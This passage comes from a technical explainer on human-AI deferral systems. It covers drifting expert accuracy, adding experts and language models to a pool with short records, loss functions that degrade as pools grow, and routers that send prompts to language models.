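If a tiring radiologist loses one percentage point every ten cases, the best window is about 72 answers, with a typical error of 6 points. The 126-answer window from Proposition 1 raises the error to more than 7 points. If the clinic uses a plain average, more data cannot bring the error below 6 points. A trainee who gains ten points over 5,000 cases changes far more slowly, so the best window grows to about 980 answers and the error falls below 2 points.

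Other changes are sudden. A physician who moves to a hospital with different cameras may diagnose the same conditions less accurately. When the expert is another model, an update can make its whole record obsolete. In either case, the clinic can keep the old record as a weak prior and collect a new context set. An update to the clinic's own classifier changes which cases the system defers, so a dermatologist may do better or worse on the new selection even though their accuracy in each class stays the same.

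For drift within a working day, Mou and colleagues make the expert's side of the optimal rule depend on time: defer case $x$ at time $t$ when

$$P_t(m_t=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x).$$

The model's side has no time index because the photographs and diagnoses don't change as the expert tires.

The researchers looked for drift in CIFAR10-H and found that accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session for only nine of the 2,571 annotators, all of whom had passed the attention checks. Each session, though, was only 200 easy photographs. The main experiment trained the system on simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators. Compared with ordinary deferral, the recurrent network raised system accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the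 gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although 200 answers were too few to confirm the smallest gain.

Most of this gain came from the daily pattern, not from monitoring the expert. A simpler version with a separate "defer" output for each of the 50 time steps did about as well. Withholding all feedback on whether the expert had been right lowered the recurrent network's result by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. It added 0.58 points during an unexpected 15-point drop in one annotator's accuracy.

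The chest X-ray experiment simulated a working week in which the radiologist's performance fell during each day and partly recovered after the midday break. Tracking these changes raised the average AUROC, a measure of how well the system ranks patients with a finding above those without it, from 0.79 to 0.84. The researchers had exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a hospital would probably be smaller. In the hate speech experiment, one simulated expert improved with practice instead of tiring, and the recurrent network gained 0.9 points there too.

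For a known expert with regular hours, a clinic could get much of the benefit by keeping separate accuracies for the early and late parts of a shift. But this splits the record again, and a new expert with 15 answers per class has too few to split further.

### When the system stops asking

A system that updates records during use can measure an expert's accuracy only on the cases it defers to that expert. If a radiologist has a bad week and the estimate drops too low, the system stops deferring to them and gets no new answers to correct it. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when the expert recovers. The strong junior's low starting estimate could go uncorrected for the same reason.

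One remedy is to defer a few cases just to measure the expert's current accuracy. Suppose the model is right on 75 percent of cases and the system believes that a radiologist is right on 60 percent. If it sends this radiologist two randomly chosen cases a day, it has 20 answers after ten working days. A cutoff of at least 16 right answers then distinguishes an accuracy of 60 percent from one of 90 percent, with about a 5 percent chance of error either way. If the radiologist is still right on only 60 percent, the test causes about three extra wrong diagnoses. The clinic can avoid these by using old cases with known answers, though this still takes the radiologist's time.

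*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* proves a bound on *regret*, the total loss beyond that of the best rule in the comparison, when the system learns only from the experts it consults. Over $T$ cases, regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, so the average excess loss per case shrinks towards zero, but halving its bound takes eight times as many cases. When the right decisions are clearer, the rate improves to $\sqrt{T}$, and halving takes four times as many. The bound also grows with the number of classes and experts. In the paper's hardest test, experts came and went while their skill drifted, in the extreme between perfect accuracy and random guessing.

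These updates require someone to establish the true diagnosis after the expert has answered. For a skin lesion, that may mean waiting for a biopsy, and a lesion the dermatologist calls harmless may never get one. The record then includes a larger share of the expert's false alarms than of their missed melanomas, so it can make the expert look better at recognising melanomas than they are. A periodic test on old cases with known diagnoses avoids this bias as well.

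Mou and colleagues suggest learning typical drift patterns from many experts, so that a few observations would be enough to predict how a new one will change. The shared starting estimate would then cover how an expert's accuracy varies over a day or a career, as well as the accuracy itself. Like any such estimate, it could be wrong for a newcomer who tires or improves in a way that nobody in the training group did.

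## What changes when an expert is added

Suppose the skin clinic has nine dermatologists in its deferral system and hires a tenth. If the network has one output per expert, it needs a tenth output and the newcomer's answers to train it. At half a minute each, the 8,000 answers per expert in the HAM10000 experiments would take the newcomer about 67 hours. The clinic then retrains the network and should test the whole system again, because retraining can change the other nine dermatologists' scores and the model's own diagnoses.

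With EA-L2D or IFD, the new expert diagnoses 105 old photographs, 15 for each diagnosis, in less than an hour. A program turns the counts from these diagnoses into a profile, and the network that already scores the other nine experts uses it to score the new one. The network's weights and the other experts' scores don't change.

A system built for a fixed pool of experts can add new ones without full retraining. *Federate the Router* (2026) tested two designs for adding three language models to a trained system, using the new models' results on 10 percent of the prompts. The first design gave each new model its own output and trained only that output. The second just computed each model's accuracy and cost on groups of similar prompts. Both systems made good use of the new models. A clinic that copied the first design would need about 800 answers from the tenth dermatologist. But the new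 output would rely on features that the network learned without the newcomer, and these may not show which cases the newcomer gets right.

Even with EA-L2D or IFD, the clinic has to reset its deferral threshold when it adds an expert. The addition can raise a photograph's largest margin but never lower it, so a threshold that deferred 20 percent of photographs with nine dermatologists will usually defer more with ten.

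### Why a larger pool can make the classifier worse

In theory, a new expert can't lower the best achievable accuracy, because the system can always ignore them. But Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding experts made trained systems less accurate. This happened because of underfitting, where the classifier fails to learn even what it could have learned from its training data.

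Their main example used ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and simulated dog specialists. Each specialist was right on 85 percent of photographs of five breeds and 75 percent of those of other dogs, and guessed on everything else. The specialists covered different breeds, so every new one added some skill. The researchers also used two collections with answers from real people. The table gives the percentage of wrong final answers.

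| Images and training loss | Small pool | Large pool |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, softmax surrogate | 42.7 (4 experts) | 48.0 (20 experts) |
| ImageNet, independent yes-or-no outputs | 45.8 (4) | 66.6 (20) |
| ImageNet, PiCCE with softmax | 42.1 (4) | 41.3 (20) |
| Mouse bone, softmax surrogate | 15.2 (2) | 16.7 (8) |
| Mouse bone, PiCCE with softmax | 15.2 (2) | 13.4 (8) |
| Colon tissue, softmax surrogate | 1.3 (2) | 3.4 (8) |
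| Colon tissue, PiCCE with softmax | 1.2 (2) | 2.0 (8) |

On ImageNet, the softmax system kept almost nine cases in ten for itself, so a worse classifier did a lot of damage.

Liu and colleagues argue that adding experts makes the right class harder to identify because it narrows the gap between the classes' shares in the softmax surrogate. Each class's share is its probability divided by 1 plus the sum of all the experts' chances of being right. With one dermatologist who is right on 70 percent of photographs like the example (0.48 melanoma, 0.40 mole, 0.12 other), the divisor is 1.7, so melanoma's share is 0.28 and mole's is 0.24. With 20 such dermatologists, the divisor is 15 and the shares fall to 0.032 and 0.027. The narrower gap can't be the whole explanation, because melanoma's share is still 1.2 times mole's, and the difference between the two classes' scores depends only on that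 ratio.

Montreuil and colleagues explain more of it by looking at individual training steps. Each expert who is right adds a term to the softmax surrogate, so if six of eight dermatologists recognise a mole, the photograph has seven times the weight it would have in ordinary classifier training. Photographs that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on cases where the choice between keeping and deferring matters least.

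Liu and colleagues' remedy, PiCCE, rewards only one expert per training case, the one with the highest current score among those who were right. The divisor becomes 1 plus the chance that at least one expert is right, so it never exceeds 2. They prove that PiCCE still leads to the optimal rule under a condition on how the experts' skills overlap. Roughly, adding the best expert to any group of colleagues must raise the chance that someone in the group is right more than adding anyone else would. The condition can fail if the best dermatologist makes the same mistakes as a colleague and a weaker dermatologist makes different ones.

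PiCCE can also make an expert's small early lead permanent. When two dermatologists both recognise a melanoma, PiCCE's training step rewards the one with the higher score and lowers the other's score as if that answer had been wrong. In a synthetic test by Montreuil and colleagues with one rare specialist, PiCCE never deferred to the specialist on the cases that needed one, while their own method did with probability 0.994.

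Their *decoupled surrogate* trains the classifier and the expert outputs with separate terms:

$$L=-\log p_y(x)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big[t_j\log u_j(x)+(1-t_j)\log\big(1-u_j(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p$ is a softmax over the diagnoses only, $u_j$ is the estimated chance that expert $j$ is right, and $t_j$ is 1 if expert $j$ was right and 0 otherwise. The weight of the expert terms is $\lambda$. A training step changes expert $j$'s score in proportion to $u_j-t_j$, whatever the other experts answered.

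Averaging the expert terms, through the factor $1/J$, may matter as much as keeping the experts' scores separate. The older design with independent yes-or-no outputs also keeps the scores separate, yet it had the worst results on ImageNet. It sums the expert terms instead of averaging them, and all its outputs share the same lower layers, so a large pool of experts probably pulls those layers towards predicting the experts and away from classifying photographs.

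Montreuil and colleagues simulated experts with heavily overlapping skills on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 to provoke the problem. When the pool grew from 8 to 32 experts, the softmax surrogate's accuracy fell from 81.5 to 71.2 percent, while the decoupled surrogate stayed at about 92 percent, close to the roughly 91 percent of a classifier without any experts. The gap was much smaller with the human answers of CIFAR-10H, where the decoupled surrogate reached 96.1 percent with 20 annotators and the softmax surrogate 95.1 percent. That test used a pretrained image network with fixed weights, which protected the shared layers. Even so, the softmax version's classifier was right on only 74 percent of photographs on average, with wide variation between runs, and deferral to people made up for most of its errors.

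The decoupled surrogate also has a guarantee that limits how many extra wrong decisions imperfect training can cause. The constant in this guarantee doesn't grow with the pool if the weight per expert, $\lambda/J$, stays fixed, but then the experts' total weight, $\lambda$, grows. If $\lambda$ stays at 1 instead, the constant rises from 4 with 8 experts to 8 with 32.

EA-L2D and IFD avoid the growing sum because their loss involves one expert at a time, so the divisor is at most 2 however many dermatologists the clinic has. An expert who joins after training can't harm the classifier, because its weights no longer change.

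### Learning about experts while they come and go

The online method of Dang and colleagues needs no context set, but it has to learn about a new expert by consulting them on real cases. It usually takes the available option with the highest score, but occasionally picks one at random to gather information about options it would otherwise ignore. Because rare choices provide little data, the method gives more weight to the results of less likely choices.

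The version behind the main guarantee chooses at random on case $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$ (capped at one half), which is 10 percent on case 1,000. The random options include the diagnoses themselves, so with seven diagnoses and ten dermatologists on duty, about 4 percent of patients at that stage would get a diagnosis chosen by chance. A dermatologist who first appears then would get about one random case in 170. At that rate, which keeps falling, the newcomer would need roughly 45,000 cases to come through before giving 105 answers, unless the scores started to favour them earlier. With a context set, the newcomer can give as many answers in an hour, without any experimenting on patients.

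The $T^{2/3}$ regret bound compares the system with the best fixed set of linear scores, chosen in hindsight. It assumes that, for training purposes, one such set is as good as choosing new scores for every case. The inputs, the experts on duty and their skill may change over time, but these changes must not depend on the system's random choices. The bound grows with the number of options to the power 1.5, so going from nine dermatologists to ten raises it by about 10 percent.

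The faster rate of $\sqrt{T}$ requires one option to hold nearly all of the total score, at least 99 percent if there are 10,000 cases. The diagnoses together contribute 1 to that total, and each available expert contributes 1 minus their expected cost, where a mistake costs about 1. An expert can therefore never hold more than half, so the leading option has to be a diagnosis. With 10,000 cases, all the experts on duty together can then contribute at most about 0.01, which means the faster rate applies only when no expert on duty is worth asking. Dang and colleagues call the condition a theoretical low-noise regime and don't claim that their experiments satisfy it.

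### Routing prompts to language models

Companies that use large language models face a more extreme version of the same problem, because developers release new models all the time. A *router* sends each prompt to one of several models, ideally the cheapest that can answer it well. According to *RouteProfile* (2026), existing routers need large-scale test runs, new data on individual prompts and retraining before they can use a new model.

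A prompt usually has no short list of possible classes, so the router needs another way to organise a model's record. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, use groups of similar prompts:

1. A text-embedding model converts a large set of training prompts into lists of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into $K$ groups. This step needs no correct answers.
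2. The router assigns each prompt in a smaller validation set, which does have correct answers, to the nearest group.
3. Every candidate model answers the validation prompts. Its profile is its error rate $\Psi_k$ in each group.
4. For a new prompt, the router finds the group and picks the model with the lowest error rate there, after adding a penalty for the model's cost.

To add a model, the company repeats only the third step. Suppose a new small model has a cost penalty of 0.01 and the existing large model has a penalty of 0.10. In one group of prompts, the small model is wrong 12 percent of the time and the large one 10 percent, so their totals are 0.13 and 0.20. In another group, the error rates are 35 and 12 percent, so the totals are 0.36 and 0.22. The router immediately sends the first group to the new model and leaves the second with the existing model.

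A second version lets a prompt belong partly to several groups. It learns the degrees of membership $z_k(x)$ from the successes and failures of the training models, and estimates a model's error as

$$\hat\gamma(x,h)=\sum_k z_k(x)\,\Psi_k(h).$$

This is the full-profile rule with groups instead of classes. The groups depend only on the prompt, so the router doesn't need a classifier's guess about the right answer.

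The theory has a counterpart to the class-level assumption. Jitkrittum and colleagues bound the extra errors of the group-based rule by the difference between a model's error on a prompt and its average error in the group. For each prompt, they take the largest such difference over all models and groups, then average over prompts. Their proof gives twice the bound that the theorem states. The bound accounts for the error from using coarse groups, but not for the noise in a short record of a model's performance.

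The bound is also very loose. A model that always gives the same answer to a prompt has an error of either 0 or 1 on it. If such a model is wrong on 20 percent of a group, its error differs from the group average by 0.20 on four prompts in five and by 0.80 on the fifth, which averages 0.32. After doubling, the bound allows at least 64 extra mistakes per hundred prompts, although sending them all to this model would cause only 20 mistakes. The theorem correctly describes what makes a group useful, but its bound is too loose to predict how well the router will work.

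Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a router on two thirds of the models in EmbedLLM, a collection of answers from 112 language models, and tested it on the rest. It did almost as well as a router trained on all 112. It also gave the best trade-off between quality and cost in most comparisons on EmbedLLM and two smaller collections of 11 models each. A method that looks up the most similar validation prompts did worse, partly because it can't use the much larger training set.

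### How few answers a new model needs

Lai and Ye (2026), in *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere*, train a router called RouteFM on 1.73 million results from four collections. In each training round, RouteFM gets the records of 6 to 24 anonymous models in random order and predicts how well each will do on new prompts. Like L2D-Pop's cross-attention, it compares the new prompt with old ones. It then compares the models with one another before scoring them.

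Lai and Ye tested RouteFM on a collection of prompts with images that they had left out of training. The table gives the average quality of the chosen model's answers, from 0 to 100. The Context-Mean baseline chooses a model by its average recorded score.

| Answers per model | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 40% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteFM | 73.2 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 76.1 |
| Group-based router of Jitkrittum and colleagues | 69.9 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 74.3 | 76.1 |
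| Context-Mean | 70.7 | 73.1 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 75.8 |

With short records, the group-based router did worse than the simple average because it divides a few answers among several groups. It overtook the average only with the longest records. What RouteFM had learned from other models helped most when data was scarce and hardly at all when it was plentiful.

In another test, a new model joined an existing pool. With eight answers from the new model, RouteFM did better than competing routers that had been refitted for the new pool. But the enlarged pool was reported to beat the original one only with 16 answers, so a new model with a very short record may not help at first. RouteFM also compares the candidates before scoring them, so a new model can change the scores of all the others, an inconvenience that EA-L2D avoids. Without this comparison, quality fell by 1.3 points with eight answers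 per model.

*LatentRouter* (2026) reports a similar gradual gain for models that accept images. Its average score for a pool with one held-out model rose from 0.771 with no answers from that model to 0.781 with 16 answers, 0.793 with 128 and 0.801 with the full set. Most of the system's quality came from the models that had not been held out.

The choice of test questions can matter as much as their number. *Breaking Model Lock-in* (2026) describes a router that profiles a new model on 200 prompts. On a measure that puts accuracy first, the router scored 0.27 with randomly chosen prompts and 0.39 with prompts chosen to be jointly most informative about a model's abilities. A clinic could choose the cases in its context set the same way. However, an expert's results on unusually revealing cases no longer give their average accuracy in a class, so the simple Beta profile would need a correction.

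A router can also start without any answers from a new model if it has a written description of that model. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) replaced the three models its router had used most and supplied only descriptions of the replacements. The router sent 98 percent of prompts to the new models and reached an average score of 54.0 percent, compared with 60.6 percent after retraining on the new pool. Descriptions work reasonably well as a start, but the router can rate two models with the same measured performance differently if their descriptions differ.

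### Picking the best of many short records

Short records make it cheap to add experts, but they also make it easy for someone to look good by luck. Suppose every dermatologist in a pool is right on 70 percent of cases, and the clinic measures each one's overall accuracy on 15 cases. The best record in the pool gets better as the pool grows, although nobody in it is any better:

| Experts in the pool | Average best raw accuracy | Average best estimate with a flat prior |
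|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

An expert's lucky record does harm when the system compares it with its own model, but not when the system merely picks that expert over an equally good colleague. If the model is right on 80 percent of some group of cases, it should handle all of them. But in 93 percent of pools of 20 dermatologists, at least one has an estimated accuracy above 80 percent. The system then defers these cases and gets ten fewer right per hundred. A profile with 15 answers per class has the same problem within each class.

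EA-L2D's cautious weight doesn't prevent this. Someone with 14 right answers out of 15 has a weight of 0.81, which is still too high, and the weight affects only the training loss. Longer records help. With 100 answers each, the highest measured accuracy among 20 people would average about 0.78. A realistic prior also helps. If dermatologists' accuracies typically vary around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the clinic can start from $\mathrm{Beta}(14,6)$ instead of the flat prior. Fourteen right answers out of 15 then give an estimate of 0.80 instead of 0.88. When the prior matches the population, this estimate is right on average even for the person with the best record.

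The clinic could also use the first 15 answers to choose an expert and 15 new ones to estimate that expert's accuracy, because luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second.

### Ties and workload

Two dermatologists with identical profiles always tie. For accuracy alone, it doesn't matter which one the system asks, so Liu and colleagues assume a fixed, arbitrary choice in their proofs. In a clinic, a fixed choice would send all of the pair's cases to one of them. Nearly equal profiles cause almost the same imbalance, since one more right answer can be enough to send one dermatologist every case in their specialty.

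The imbalance can also lower accuracy, because the busiest expert may tire, as in the simulations of Zhang and colleagues. A clinic can choose at random among experts whose margins are nearly equal, but it must decide how much accuracy to give up for a fairer division of work. If two dermatologists are right on 90 and 88 percent of cases in a class, splitting the cases evenly gives, on average, one fewer correct answer per hundred than sending them all to the better dermatologist.

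Limits on working time require a different kind of rule. Suppose two photographs arrive, and D and G each have time for only one.

| | D's chance of being right | G's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Second photograph | 0.80 | 0.40 |

If the system handles the photographs in order, it gives the first to D and the second to G, for an expected 1.30 correct answers. The opposite assignment gives 1.65, because G is nearly as good as D on the first photograph and D's time is more valuable on the second. The profiles contain enough information to find this assignment, but the system has to assign several cases together, or at least account for the value of D's time on other cases, instead of choosing the largest margin case by case.

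### Strengths that the classifier can't recognise

A clinic may hire an expert because its model does badly on certain diagnoses, but the system uses that same model's probabilities to estimate how useful the expert is.

Suppose dermatologist V recognises 95 percent of a rare skin cancer and 40 percent of everything else. On one group of photographs, the model gives probabilities of 0.60 for mole, 0.05 for the rare cancer and 0.35 for other diagnoses. The true frequencies are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. The full-profile rule estimates V's chance of being right as

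$$0.05\times0.95+0.95\times0.40=0.43,$$

so it keeps the cases and answers "mole", which is right 30 percent of the time. V would be right on 67.5 percent. IFD has the same difficulty, because the model's probability for V's best class is only 0.05. More answers from V wouldn't help, since V's profile is already correct.

The clinic can recalibrate the model on labelled photographs. It could also record V's accuracy on groups of similar-looking photographs, as the group-based language-model router does with prompts. That would show directly that V does well on photographs like these, regardless of the class the model predicts.

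Neither remedy is enough if V's specialty is missing from the clinic's list of diagnoses. The classifier then has no probability for it, and V's profile has no entry for it. The clinic would have to add the diagnosis, collect examples and retrain the classifier. Similarly, a language model's profile won't reflect a new ability until someone adds prompts that test it.
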